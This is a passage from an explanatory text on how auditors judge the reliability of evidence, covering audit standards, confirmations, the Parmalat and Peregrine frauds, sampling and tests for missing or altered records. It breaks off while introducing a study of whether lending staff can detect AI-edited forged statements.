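Accounting firms were among those who commented on the draft rule, and several commenters objected to how much work it seemed to demand. They read it as requiring auditors to test a client's computer controls and find them effective before using any outside information the client supplied. One noted that small and mid-sized companies may have no controls that an auditor can test. The PCAOB replied that it had not intended this, and rewrote the second step so that auditors could check the information itself instead. It also declined to prescribe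 how much checking they must do, since less important evidence needs less work.

When the SEC approved the rule, it encouraged the PCAOB to provide the guidance that commenters still wanted on the second step. The PCAOB responded in September 2025 with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence*. The PCAOB will not treat a lack of separate testing as a breach of its standards if the auditor concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that changes have made the information unreliable. The auditor has to base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to the audit and the results of other work, including the first step. The PCAOB also promised further examples from its chief auditor's office.

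This concession saves work and seems reasonable for, say, a carrier's delivery records at a company with no sign of trouble. It would be hard to justify in an audit of managers who had access to the files and would benefit from changing them. Most of what the auditor knows about how the company handled a file may also come from those managers.

### What the 2026 draft of ISA 500 would change

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, may soon go further. In August 2026 the IAASB published a draft revision, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

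AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) describes a draft that would require auditors to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable. At present they must "consider" this. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information can have some of these attributes and lack others. For example, a contractor's report may be authentic, in that the contractor really wrote it, but biased because the firm was paying.

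Under a new requirement, auditors would have to obtain evidence that information is reliable, either by testing the controls that protect it or by some other procedure. These options resemble those in paragraph .10A, but the requirement would also apply to records the firm made itself. The IAASB would also remove from ISA 200 the sentence about accepting records as genuine, which would answer the PIOB's complaint.

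Under the draft, the auditor would decide which of the five attributes matter for a particular test. According to AUASB, the draft also makes clear that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. The IAASB decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, so an inspector might find it hard to tell how seriously an auditor had considered forgery. The general rules on documenting an audit would still apply.

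A companion proposal would let auditors respond to some risks that are not "significant" by testing controls alone, without checking the underlying transactions. ISA 240 (Revised) treats every identified risk of material fraud as significant, so auditors who suspected falsified records could not rely on controls alone, but auditors who had failed to identify the risk might do so.

The IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). It proposes to allow at least 18 months before they take effect, so they are unlikely to apply to periods beginning before about mid-2029.

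### What a written representation can support

Near the end of an audit, managers sign written representations, which are statements that certain facts are true. Under ISA 240 (Revised), they must state that they accept and have fulfilled their responsibility for the controls against fraud. They must also state that they have told the auditor about any fraud or suspected fraud they know of that involves management or employees important to those controls, and about any allegations of fraud affecting the accounts that came from employees, former employees, regulators or others.

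A signed representation from managers is good evidence that they made the statement and accepted responsibility for it. It may prompt an honest manager to remember an allegation nobody had mentioned, and makes it harder for a dishonest one to claim later that the auditor never asked. But it is very weak evidence that the statement is true, because a signed answer is no more independent of management than an unsigned one.

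A manager's signature is weak evidence of honesty, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 99% of honest managers sign, as do 95% of managers who are hiding something. An auditor who starts with a 50% suspicion should lower it only to 49% if the manager signs, but raise it to 83% if the manager refuses, because dishonest managers refuse five times as often in this example.

Representations are also poor evidence that records are complete. Managers can disclose only the frauds they know about, so an honest manager will sign even if a technician has been leaving failures out of the log for years.

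### Ranking the evidence for one safety test

Suppose the cold-storage company cools its rooms with ammonia, which is poisonous, and claims that it tested the leak alarms on 3 March and that all 24 sensors worked. An auditor who arrives a year later might rank the available evidence as follows.

| Rank | Evidence | Who made it | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal log, sent to the auditor by an alarm-monitoring company | The monitoring company's computer | The monitoring company |
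| 2 | Test report, sent to the auditor by the contractor who ran the test | The contractor | The contractor |
| 3 | Log from the alarm control panel, under controls that the auditor has tested | The firm's equipment | Two IT administrators |
| 4 | PDF of the contractor's report, from the firm's files | The contractor | Anyone with access to the files, including the operations manager |
| 5 | Checklist in a spreadsheet | The firm's technician | The technician and the operations manager |
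| 6 | Signed statement that the test took place | The operations manager | The operations manager |

The monitoring company's log ranks highest because a computer recorded the signals as they arrived and the firm never held the record. If the log shows 24 alarms within an hour on 3 March, the test almost certainly happened, unless the monitoring company is helping the firm or someone sent false signals from the warehouse. The log would not show whether each sensor responded at the right concentration of gas.

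The contractor's report probably would show this, so it is more useful for judging whether the alarms worked properly. It ranks lower as evidence that the test took place because a person wrote it, and that person wanted to be hired again. As in Gujarat, the contractor could have invented the readings without leaving the office.

Ranking the firm's control-panel log above the contractor's PDF is the most debatable choice, since a strict preference for outside sources would put the PDF first. The log ranks higher because only two administrators could have changed it, while the PDF spent a year in a folder that the operations manager could open. This ranking depends on the access controls having worked throughout that year, which testing them today would not establish. If the administrators reported to the operations manager and would change an entry when asked, the log would rank below the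 PDF.

The auditor can check the PDF against the contractor's own copy. If they match, the PDF is as reliable as the second-ranked report, but it adds no new evidence because it is the same report.

The technician may have filled in the checklist honestly during the test, but a spreadsheet is easy to edit or create afterwards. The checklist still ranks above the manager's statement because it contains details the auditor can check, such as the technician's name and the time each sensor sounded. If the technician was on leave that day, the auditor has reason to doubt the checklist. The statement ranks last because the manager wrote it for the audit, a year after the event, and has the most to lose by admitting that no test took place.

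Agreement between documents is stronger evidence when they come from separate sources. The operations manager could have produced the checklist and the statement in one afternoon, so their agreement means little. The manager would probably need help from two other companies to fake both the monitoring log and the contractor's report.

All six documents could be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the alarms. The firm might have run the same test on 1 March, seen five sensors fail, and kept no record of it. The auditor should ask the monitoring company for its log for several weeks around 3 March, since a request for that day alone would not reveal an earlier test.

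## Getting evidence from outside the firm

In the alarm example, the two highest-ranked records came to the auditor directly from other companies. Auditors call a reply obtained this way a confirmation. Most confirmations are about money. For example, the auditor asks a bank how much the firm has on deposit, or asks a customer how much it owes the firm. The same method works for other facts, such as whether a contractor tested 24 sensors on 3 March.

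The international standard on confirmations is ISA 505. The PCAOB adopted the current US standard, AS 2310, in September 2023, and it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Both depend on the auditor keeping control of the exchange, from sending the requests to receiving the replies.

Two frauds show what can happen when the auditor loses that control. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after its €3.95 billion account at Bank of America turned out not to exist. Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, failed in July 2012. Its owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, had stolen about $215 million from customers over twenty years and forged bank papers to hide the theft. Similar forgeries featured in the later collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company.

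### Choosing whom to ask

Under ISA 505 the auditor decides what to ask and who should answer. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English accountancy institute, recommends writing to a named person who knows about the matter. It adds that an auditor may need to ask about terms and conditions as well as the balance. For example, a bank could confirm a deposit of $10 million without saying whether the firm has pledged the money as security for a loan.

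A firm can interfere with an auditor's request for outside evidence by suggesting who should receive it. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), Peregrine's outside auditor relied on the firm's accounting staff to prepare the request and identify the recipient.

A firm can also restrict who answers an auditor's questions. In a related case, *United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission vs. U.S. Bank, N.A* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa found it undisputed that Wasendorf told his bank in January 2008 not to allow balance confirmations on the customer account. The next year he asked it to send all questions about the account to two named managers. He repeatedly told the bank to let him know if anyone asked about the account. A letter to the right branch might therefore have gone unanswered or alerted Wasendorf.

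Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor contact someone outside the firm. They may have an honest reason, such as a legal dispute with a customer. ICAEW explains that if the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must consider how it affects the audit and report it to the people who oversee management.

### Finding the address

An auditor who writes to a bank to confirm a balance should get the bank's address from a source the firm can't alter, not from a letterhead or bank statement the firm supplied. Wasendorf rented P.O. Box 706 in Cedar Falls, Iowa, and put it on a forged bank statement as the bank's address, so letters that regulators and auditors meant for the bank came to him. He filled in the false balance on the form, forged a bank employee's signature and mailed it back.

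The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that audited Peregrine for compliance, sent its requests to the box too. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), Roth, then the NFA's president, told senators that the address came from a letter in which the bank supposedly acknowledged the customer account. That letter was also forged, so the NFA was relying on one false document to decide where to check the others.

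Roth defended using a P.O. box by explaining that banks often use them to manage large numbers of requests. That is a fair point, so an auditor can't judge an address by how it looks. But calling U.S. Bank on an independently found number would probably have exposed this one. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* quotes an unnamed source who said the box was not registered to the bank.

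### Sending the request and receiving the reply

The auditor should post the request personally, since a manager who handles it can redirect it or throw it away. Even this is not enough if the firm has prepared the envelope. Peregrine's outside auditor posted the request herself, but it still went to Wasendorf.

Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that it had three accounts at Bank of America. According to American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request to check the accounts, but it is unclear whether the auditor sent the request or let Bonlat send it. The bank said it never received the request.

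Three months later a reply appeared, dated 6 March 2003 and on the bank's stationery. It listed a deposit of $336 million and two securities accounts worth $849 million and $3.54 billion. It was signed in the name of a real employee in the New York office that had supposedly received the request, but she later denied signing it. Just Food's *Italy* cites an Italian newspaper report that the company had copied the bank's logo with a scanner.

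The auditor had a letter with the right logo, a real employee's name and figures that supported Bonlat's accounts. Calling the supposed signatory through the bank's switchboard would have helped, as would posting a second request without Bonlat's involvement. Examining the letter more closely might not have helped. The auditor also had reason to be suspicious before any reply came because, as American Banker notes, Parmalat had raised about $5 billion from bonds over several years while reporting a great deal of cash.

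The second request came only after other doubts had surfaced. Time's *How It All Went So Sour* reports that in November 2003 auditors and Italy's stock market regulator took an interest in Epicurum, an investment fund that Parmalat had invented to take over some of Bonlat's fictitious assets. Grant Thornton then wrote to Bank of America. The bank replied that it had no account relationship with Bonlat and that the March letter was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. This request had reached the bank, and the reply was enough to expose a fraud of nearly €4 billion. The Taipei Times (2003) dates the reply to the Wednesday before Parmalat's announcement on Friday 19 December.

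Grant Thornton said that Parmalat had duped it. Italian authorities arrested two Grant Thornton auditors at the end of the month. An arrest does not prove guilt, but having the auditor control the post offers no protection if the auditor is helping the firm.

### Silence and disagreement

A positive confirmation request asks the outside party to reply whether or not it agrees. A negative request asks for a reply only if it disagrees, so the auditor treats silence as agreement. That is dangerous when the firm may have intercepted the letter. The FRC, which sets UK auditing standards, prohibits negative requests. Under its version of ISA 505, a partial reply or a letter returned undelivered also counts as a non-response.

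When nobody answers a confirmation request, the auditor has to find other evidence. AS 2310 gives examples of these alternative procedures, according to the SEC's order approving the standard. The auditor might look for a later payment from the customer in records obtained from the bank. A firm can exploit the missing reply by offering a copy of the customer's order from its own files, but that evidence doesn't come directly from outside the firm.

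A reply that differs from the firm's records is called an exception. It may have an innocent cause, such as a payment still in the post, or it may be the best evidence in the audit. The NFA received an exception in May 2011.

Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million in the account at U.S. Bank. The firm's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked a banker there to confirm the balance. On 13 May the banker emailed the NFA the true figure, $7,181,336.36. When Wasendorf heard, he told her there had been a mistake and asked for a copy of the form. On the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. The NFA accepted it without question, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa.

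The man whose account the NFA was checking sent a forged correction that gave a figure thirty times the original. An auditor could have exposed the forgery by replying to an email the NFA already had from the banker, but none did, and the fraud lasted another fourteen months.

Consultants whom the NFA hired to review its audits offered some explanation. *PFGBest Update* (2013), from Attain Alternatives' critical brokerage blog, summarises their report as finding that the field supervisor never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's papers, and that the junior auditor accepted the corrected form and assumed the supervisor would deal with the matter. Of the 23 NFA staff who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012, 18 were fresh out of college.

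### Electronic confirmations

In the summer of 2012 the NFA told Peregrine that it was moving to web-based confirmations, which the firm had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised them on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving a signed confession. The NFA sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had the manager join a conference call, in which he or she put the balance at about $5 million. According to Roth, Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer funds, just over half of it at U.S. Bank.

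The NFA's chairman credited its auditors with uncovering the fraud. Attain Alternatives was less impressed, because the consultants' report traced the move away from paper confirmations to Bank of America, which had stopped accepting them some time after 2008. In either case, Wasendorf was apparently worried about a confirmation request he couldn't intercept.

An electronic confirmation service helps mainly by checking the credentials of whoever answers for the bank. Bloxham (2012), in *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*, put the cost of confirming all of a firm's accounts at one bank for a given date at $23 to $115, so price was hardly an obstacle. She also warned that hackers could attack the service and that no public body formally oversaw the main provider. Checking credentials also does not establish that an authorised banker is telling the truth.

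The NFA later proposed requiring brokers to give it view-only access to their bank balances. An auditor with such access can skip the letter. But the access helps verify past conduct only if the bank has kept the old balances and the auditor can see them.

### How well do confirmations work?

*A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008) found that academic research supports a more cautious view of confirmations than that of practitioners, who often regard them as one of the most persuasive forms of evidence. Confirmations are of limited use for checking many of the claims that managers make in accounts, and SEC enforcement cases include a number of false and forged ones. *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process* (2010), by the same researchers, returned to those cases when regulators were asking whether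 confirmations give persuasive evidence at all.

Like other lists of known frauds, enforcement cases can't show how often people forge confirmations. They also leave out the ordinary audits in which a customer's honest reply answered the auditor's question.

To judge the evidence from a batch of requests asking customers to confirm their balances, an auditor needs to know how many customers reply and how many of those would notice a wrong balance. Researchers can measure the second figure by putting deliberate errors in some of the requests and counting the objections.

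Suppose a firm has inflated ten customers' debts and, to use invented rates, 60% of customers reply to the auditor and half of those notice the error. On average, three of the ten will object, three will wrongly agree and four will not reply. The chance that nobody objects is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰), so the auditor will almost certainly learn that something is wrong. If the firm has inflated only one debt, the chance of no objection is 70%. If the firm gave the auditor false addresses for the ten customers, it could answer for them and confirm all ten debts.

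A customer has good reason to object to a bill that is too high but may keep quiet about one that is too low.

### Other outside sources

Confirmations are only one way to get evidence from outside the firm. Suppose the cold-storage company's auditor suspects that the log leaves out a compressor failure one night in August. Several people outside the company may know something about it.

| Source | What it could show | How the firm could capture it | How it could be mistaken |
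|---|---|---|---|
| Repair company | An engineer replaced a part | Promising more work for a redated invoice | The invoice gives the billing date, not the repair date |
| Supermarket | Thawed stock arrived the next day | Paying a refund in return for silence | The stock thawed in the supermarket's own lorry |
| Electricity company's meter | Power use fell overnight | Tampering with the meter | The clock is wrong, or other equipment hid the fall |
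| Food-safety regulator | An inspector found a fault | Preparing the site for an announced visit | The inspector checked another room |
| Former technician | The manager ordered staff not to log the failure | A severance deal that discourages talking | The technician has confused two nights |

None of these sources shows the temperature of every room that night. The meter comes closest to an automatic record of the event, but it measures electricity, so the auditor has to infer the room temperatures.

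An honest outsider can also confirm something true that does not answer the auditor's question. Peregrine's customers could have confirmed how much the firm owed them, and their replies might have matched the firm's books even though most of the money was missing from the bank.

Regulators' files need particular care, because much of what they contain comes from the firm. Peregrine sent the NFA a false report on its customer funds every day. An auditor who obtained these reports from the NFA would have received Peregrine's own figures.

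A regulator's findings are more valuable, though they too can be wrong. The CFTC's 1999 audit of Peregrine found "intentional misstatements or omissions" and recommended referring the matter for enforcement. Reviews in 2007 and 2008 missed the fraud, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews* (2012). An auditor who asked only for the latest reviews would have been reassured by them.

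Some outsiders have the evidence without realising what it means. The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank, alleges that a banker had read a Peregrine statement showing about $90 million in an account that never held more than $54 million. Her job was to look after a valued client, not to audit him. An auditor who wants a banker to notice such a gap has to send her the firm's figure and ask whether it is right.

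Lenders and possible buyers sometimes get closer to the truth because their own money is at stake. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* summarizes its complaint, which describes a December 2003 meeting between a New York investment firm and Parmalat's chairman and his son about buying the company. When one of the visitors remarked on Parmalat's large cash holdings, the son replied that the cash was not there and that the company had only €500 million. The visitors insisted that Parmalat disclose the truth, and ended the talks when it would not. An auditor can't rely on such people to come forward, but can ask why a possible buyer or lender recently withdrew.

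### Former employees and whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal that a firm keeps double books, and in the fraud examiners' survey, frauds came to light most often through tips. A former technician might tell the auditor that the August log used to show −9 °C, who changed it and where an old copy is. If the auditor finds the copy, the case no longer depends on the technician's word.

Whistleblowers can be wrong because they saw only part of what happened, are repeating gossip or misremember a date. Some have a grudge, but we would also expect one in somebody who lost a job for objecting to false records. Asking for details that the auditor can check is more useful than trying to judge the person's motives.

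Firms can also influence which former employees an auditor meets. If managers supply the names, they will probably omit anyone who left after an argument. The auditor should find some former staff independently, talk to them away from the firm and protect their identities. Even then, a confidentiality agreement or the fear of losing a reference may keep people quiet.

The absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence of honesty, because a fraud with few participants has few people who can report it. The review of the NFA's audits found that no whistleblower or customer had complained about Peregrine. Wasendorf had made sure that his staff knew very little. In the confession that FraudBytes (2012) quotes, he wrote that he had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened and that nobody else had online access to the account.

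### When do several sources count as several?

Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose an auditor has three, and each would wrongly support a false record 20% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one manager controls all three, so that either all of them support the false record or none do, the chance is 20%.

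The next table adds two intermediate cases. Its last column starts from an even chance that the record is false and assumes that all three sources would support a true record.

| Who controls the sources | Chance that all three support a false record | Probability that the record is false once they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; they are independent | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% chance that one manager controls all three; otherwise independent | 2.7% | 2.6% |
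| One manager controls two; the third is independent | 4% | 3.8% |
| One manager controls all three | 20% | 16.7% |

Even a 10% chance that the same manager controls the sources more than triples the risk that they agree on something false. Adding sources won't remove that added risk if the manager might control the new ones too. Sources can also share an error without any dishonesty, as when a regulator and a newspaper both repeat a figure from the firm's press release.

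The Peregrine case shows how badly counting documents can mislead. Roth listed seven kinds of forged record that supposedly came from U.S. Bank: statements, confirmations, printouts of online balances, cashier's checks, acknowledgment letters, deposit tickets and receipts. If these had been independent sources, each with a 20% chance of wrongly supporting the reported balance, the chance of all seven doing so would have been about 1 in 78,000. But one man had forged them all, so an eighth document from him would have added almost nothing, while a phone call to the bank revealed the true balance.

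## Testing the firm's records for missing and altered items

An auditor could expose Peregrine's false balance by calling U.S. Bank, because the bank kept its own record of the account. Most of what happens inside a firm leaves no outside record, so the auditor still has to test the firm's files for missing and altered items.

### Choosing the direction of the test

To test whether records are complete, an auditor starts with independent evidence of an event and looks for it in the records, whereas a test of existence starts with the record and looks for the event. PCAOB's *AU Section 326 Evidential Matter* (1980), an American standard that newer ones have replaced, uses a stock count to illustrate tests of completeness. The auditor watches the firm's staff count goods in a warehouse, writes down some of the counts, and later checks them against the firm's stock list to find goods that were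 left off. The auditor also accounts for every numbered tag and count sheet that the staff used, because losing a sheet would leave all the goods on it out of the total.

The trace has to be independent of the record. Suppose the auditor of the cold-storage company looks for unlogged compressor failures by going through repair invoices in the maintenance office. A manager who kept a failure out of the log may have removed the invoice too. Asking the repair company for a list of all its visits would be better. But the manager may have called a different repair company that night, so the auditor should also check the bank's records for payments to unfamiliar names.

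### How many items to check

Auditors can rarely check everything, so they check a sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the entries in a log are false and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each entry has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case, the sample contains at least one false entry:

chance of picking at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

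If 5% of the entries are false, a random sample of 59 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one. Detecting rarer faults takes much larger samples.

| Share of entries that are false | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the fault rate gives roughly the number of randomly chosen entries an auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If 5% of entries are faulty, this gives 60, and the exact figure is 59. The length of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 59 entries are about as informative for a log of 100,000 as for one of 5,000.

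These figures depend on the auditor choosing a sample that the firm can't predict and recognising any false entry in it. The auditor is much less certain to recognise a false entry when someone has forged the supporting papers.

Random samples are also poor at finding a single important falsehood. If a manager altered one reading out of 10,000, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. The auditor would have to check 9,500 readings for a 95% chance. When an audit concerns a particular failure, checking every record from the week of the failure makes more sense than spreading the same effort over the year.

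An auditor who samples from the firm's list can't find an item that isn't on it. Suppose the cold-storage company had 1,000 incidents and deleted 50 from its register before the auditor arrived. The other 950 entries are all true, so the auditor could check 59, 299 or all 950 of them and find nothing wrong. In the formula, *p* is the share of faulty entries on the list, which is zero even though 5% of the incidents are missing. The chance of finding a fault, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is therefore zero for any sample size *n*.

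The formula becomes useful again if the auditor samples the repair company's visits and looks for each one in the firm's register. If 5% of the visits have no entry in the register, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor can't sample incidents that never led to a repair visit, such as a failure that the night shift fixed by restarting the compressor.

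### Gaps in the numbering and totals that disagree

Some deletions leave gaps in a numbered sequence. If incident reports are numbered consecutively and the register jumps from 411 to 413, the auditor can ask for report 412. The gap may be innocent, since many computer systems use up a number whenever somebody starts a form and cancels it. The auditor can check this explanation against the other gaps. It is less convincing if the register has only three gaps in two years and each coincides with a customer's complaint.

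An unbroken sequence of report numbers is weaker evidence that the records are complete than a gap is that a report is missing, because a manager may have renumbered the reports or never opened one for an incident. Renumbering is harder if copies have already left the firm. An insurer that holds a copy of report 430, about a fire in June, will notice if the firm's report 430 now describes a broken door.

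Paper records can make gaps harder to hide. In draft guidance in 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories, gave the example of bound notebooks stamped for official use. According to FDAnews' *Draft Guidance Seeks to Clarify Basics of Data Integrity*, missing pages or tampering would be visible in such a notebook. The FDA also objected to staff writing data on loose paper, copying it out and throwing the paper away, since nobody can then check the copy against the original.

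An auditor can also look for missing items by comparing totals. Suppose the cold-storage company began the year with 1,000 pallets. Its customers' own records show that they delivered 12,000 more and collected 11,800. There should be 1,200 pallets left, but the auditor counts 1,150. The missing 50 may have thawed and gone to a waste contractor without anyone logging an incident. Or they may have been stolen, or somebody may have miscounted. The comparison can't show which of these happened, but the waste contractor's invoices might.

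Totals can agree even when the records are wrong. If a manager leaves out a loss of 50 pallets and invents a collection of 50, the totals will still agree. A reconciliation is much more useful when at least one of the totals comes from outside the firm, as the customers' figures do here.

### Estimating how many incidents are on neither list

An auditor can use two incomplete lists of the same kind of event to roughly estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose the cold-storage company's register has 90 incidents for the year. An outside source, such as an association of its customers, lists 40, and 30 incidents appear on both.

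The register contains 30 of the 40 incidents on the outside list, or 75%. If it is equally complete for all other incidents, its 90 entries are 75% of the total:

estimated total = 90 × 40 ÷ 30 = 120

The two lists together contain 100 different incidents (90 + 40 − 30), so about 20 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release some of the fish, then check what share of a later catch has marks.

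With an overlap of only 30, chance could easily move the estimate by 15 in either direction. Matching errors can also distort it. If the auditor fails to match five incidents because their dates differ between the two lists, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 144.

The calculation is valid only if being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because an incident that sets off a loud alarm or thaws a truckload of food is likely to be on both lists, while a brief failure at night may be on neither. The next table shows a case in which there were 280 incidents but the auditor would see the same three numbers.

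| | Visible incidents | Quiet incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| In the firm's register | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| On the outside list | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The method gives the correct total for the visible incidents (60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80), but no outsider heard about the quiet ones, so the estimate of 120 misses more than half of the incidents. If the auditor can divide the incidents by type, it is safer to estimate each type separately and to make no estimate for types that the outside source could not have recorded.

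Managers can also defeat the method if they know which outside list the auditor will use. They can add the ten incidents that are on the list but not in the register, giving the register 100 entries, including all 40 on the list. The estimate becomes 100 × 40 ÷ 40 = 100, so the register looks complete while the other 20 incidents remain hidden. An auditor should obtain a copy of the register before revealing which outside list they will check it against.

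The estimate is most useful as a warning, since a result well above the number of known incidents is a good reason to search further. A result close to that number is weak evidence that the records are complete, because dishonesty and the tendency to notice visible incidents both push the estimate down.

### Looking for alterations

The cold-storage manager who changed a reading from −9 °C to −19 °C left a complete and plausible log. The auditor needs either a record of the edit or an older version of the reading to discover the change.

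Many computer systems keep a change log, or audit trail, which records who edited an entry, when, and what it said before. The FDA expects drug companies' audit trails to be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped, so that an inspector can reconstruct how someone created, modified or deleted a record.

Searching the whole change log is better than looking up the history of a few sampled entries. The auditor might list every reading edited more than a week after it was taken, then count how many of those edits moved a reading from outside the limit to inside it. Honest corrections should go in both directions. If 30 of 31 late edits turned a failure into a pass, the auditor should ask about all of them.

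The auditor also needs to know whether the change log was always running. An administrator may be able to switch it off or change a stored value directly in the database, bypassing the program that records edits. A log designed to reveal tampering would make this harder, but an ordinary one gives little protection against the people who run it. The old PCAOB standard warned that checking the records alone might not reduce the risk enough when information exists only electronically. The auditor would then also have to test the controls over that information, or consider the effect on the audit report.

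File metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, can also reveal an edit. If a test report dated 3 March has a creation date of 12 November, someone may have written it in November. However, moving a file to a new server can also change its creation date, and someone can backdate a new file by setting back the computer's clock. Metadata is therefore better for finding documents to investigate than for proving that they are genuine.

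Comparing the records with a backup is more direct. A computer can compare every reading in today's log with the same reading in a backup from September and list the differences. If the manager made the change in October, it will be on the list, but a change made before the backup won't be. The auditor should ask for the oldest backups at the start of the audit, before the firm reuses the storage, and preferably get them from a hosting company that the manager doesn't control.

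Financial auditors look for alterations in several main places, one of which is the journal, the list of entries that add to or adjust the accounts. A manager who can't change thousands of sales records may be able to change the total with one entry at the end of the year. Auditors therefore look for entries made after the books should have closed, entries without an explanation, large round amounts, rarely used accounts, and entries by senior people who don't normally do bookkeeping. Before searching, they need to know that they have all the entries. If an account began the year at $2 million and ended it at $9.4 million, its entries should add up to $7.4 million. If they add up to only $7.1 million, the firm has left something out of the file it gave the auditors.

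An auditor can also search a temperature log for suspicious entries. Forty readings typed in during the same minute are suspicious if the technician was supposed to walk from room to room. The technician may have copied them from a notebook, so the auditor would next ask to see it.

### Digit analysis

In many sets of financial figures, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with each digit *d*:

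expected share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The formula predicts that 30.1% of the numbers will begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and 4.6% with 9. Growth helps explain this. A company whose sales grow by 10% a year takes about seven years to get from $1 million to $2 million, and its sales figure begins with 1 throughout. Getting from $9 million to $10 million takes only about one year.

People who invent numbers may not know that low first digits are usually more common in real financial records, and may spread the first digits too evenly. An auditor can count the first digits of all the firm's invoices and examine any group that is much larger than expected. For example, if managers must approve every payment of $5,000 or more, many invoices for $4,900 may mean that somebody is splitting payments to avoid approval.

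Benford's law applies best to figures that range over several orders of magnitude, such as payments from $10 to $1 million. It is useless for checking the first digits of temperatures from a freezer kept between −18 °C and −22 °C, because nearly all the readings in an honest log will start with 1 or 2. It is also unsuitable for invoice numbers, which the firm assigns in order, and for retail prices, which shops often set at figures like $9.99.

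Even with suitable data, Benford's law can't reveal a small number of forgeries or a uniform change to every invoice. Out of 10,000 honest invoices, about 458 should begin with 9, give or take about 20 by chance, so adding 20 false invoices that begin with 9 changes the count by no more than ordinary variation. If a manager raises every genuine invoice by 10%, all of them are false, but their first digits will still follow the law because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount doesn't change the pattern.

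For measurements, the last digits are often more useful. If a thermometer reads to a tenth of a degree and the temperature varies enough, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time. A technician who invents readings may use some digits too often. The spread of the readings can also reveal invented numbers, as it did in Gujarat, where too many fell just below the limit. But technicians who took real readings may round them, and an honest plant may run close to the limit to save money. An odd pattern therefore shows the auditor where to look but does not establish that anyone lied.

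### Most alerts may be false

Another difficulty is that an automatic test applied to every document can flag more genuine documents than false ones. Suppose a firm has 10,000 documents, 1% of them false, and a test catches 90% of the false documents but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. The test would flag 90 false documents and 495 genuine ones.

| | False documents | Genuine documents | Total |
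|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are for false documents. Most alerts are wrong even though the test sounds accurate, because there are so many genuine documents that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the false ones. If each alert takes two hours to investigate, the auditor will spend nearly 1,000 hours on genuine documents.

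An auditor who finds ten false alerts in a row may stop taking alerts seriously. In the example, the chance that ten randomly chosen alerts are all false is nearly 20%, even if the test works as designed. The firm's managers can also use those ten false alerts to argue that the remaining ones are probably false.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Applying an equally good one to the 585 flagged documents would leave about 81 forgeries and 25 genuine documents flagged, so more than three quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 19 forgeries. If both tests flag the same harmless feature, such as an unusual font, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

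Narrowing the search can work even better. Suppose the auditor has reason to suspect a manager who handled 500 of the documents, 10% of which are false. The first test alone would flag 45 of the 50 false documents and about 22 of the 450 genuine ones. The improvement comes from the other evidence that led the auditor to this manager's documents.

### Can people recognise a forged document?

A reviewer who looks at documents one by one also makes both kinds of mistake. Most research on how often this happens has tested people who aren't auditors, and forgeries are changing quickly as AI tools improve.

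*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three people who had worked in lending. The researchers had AI agents change the names, addresses and identifying numbers on 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips, tax forms and similar papers from one person, producing 134 forged PDFs in the names of three fictitious loan applicants. Each reviewer assessed one applicant's file as in an ordinary loan review, without being told that anything was forged.

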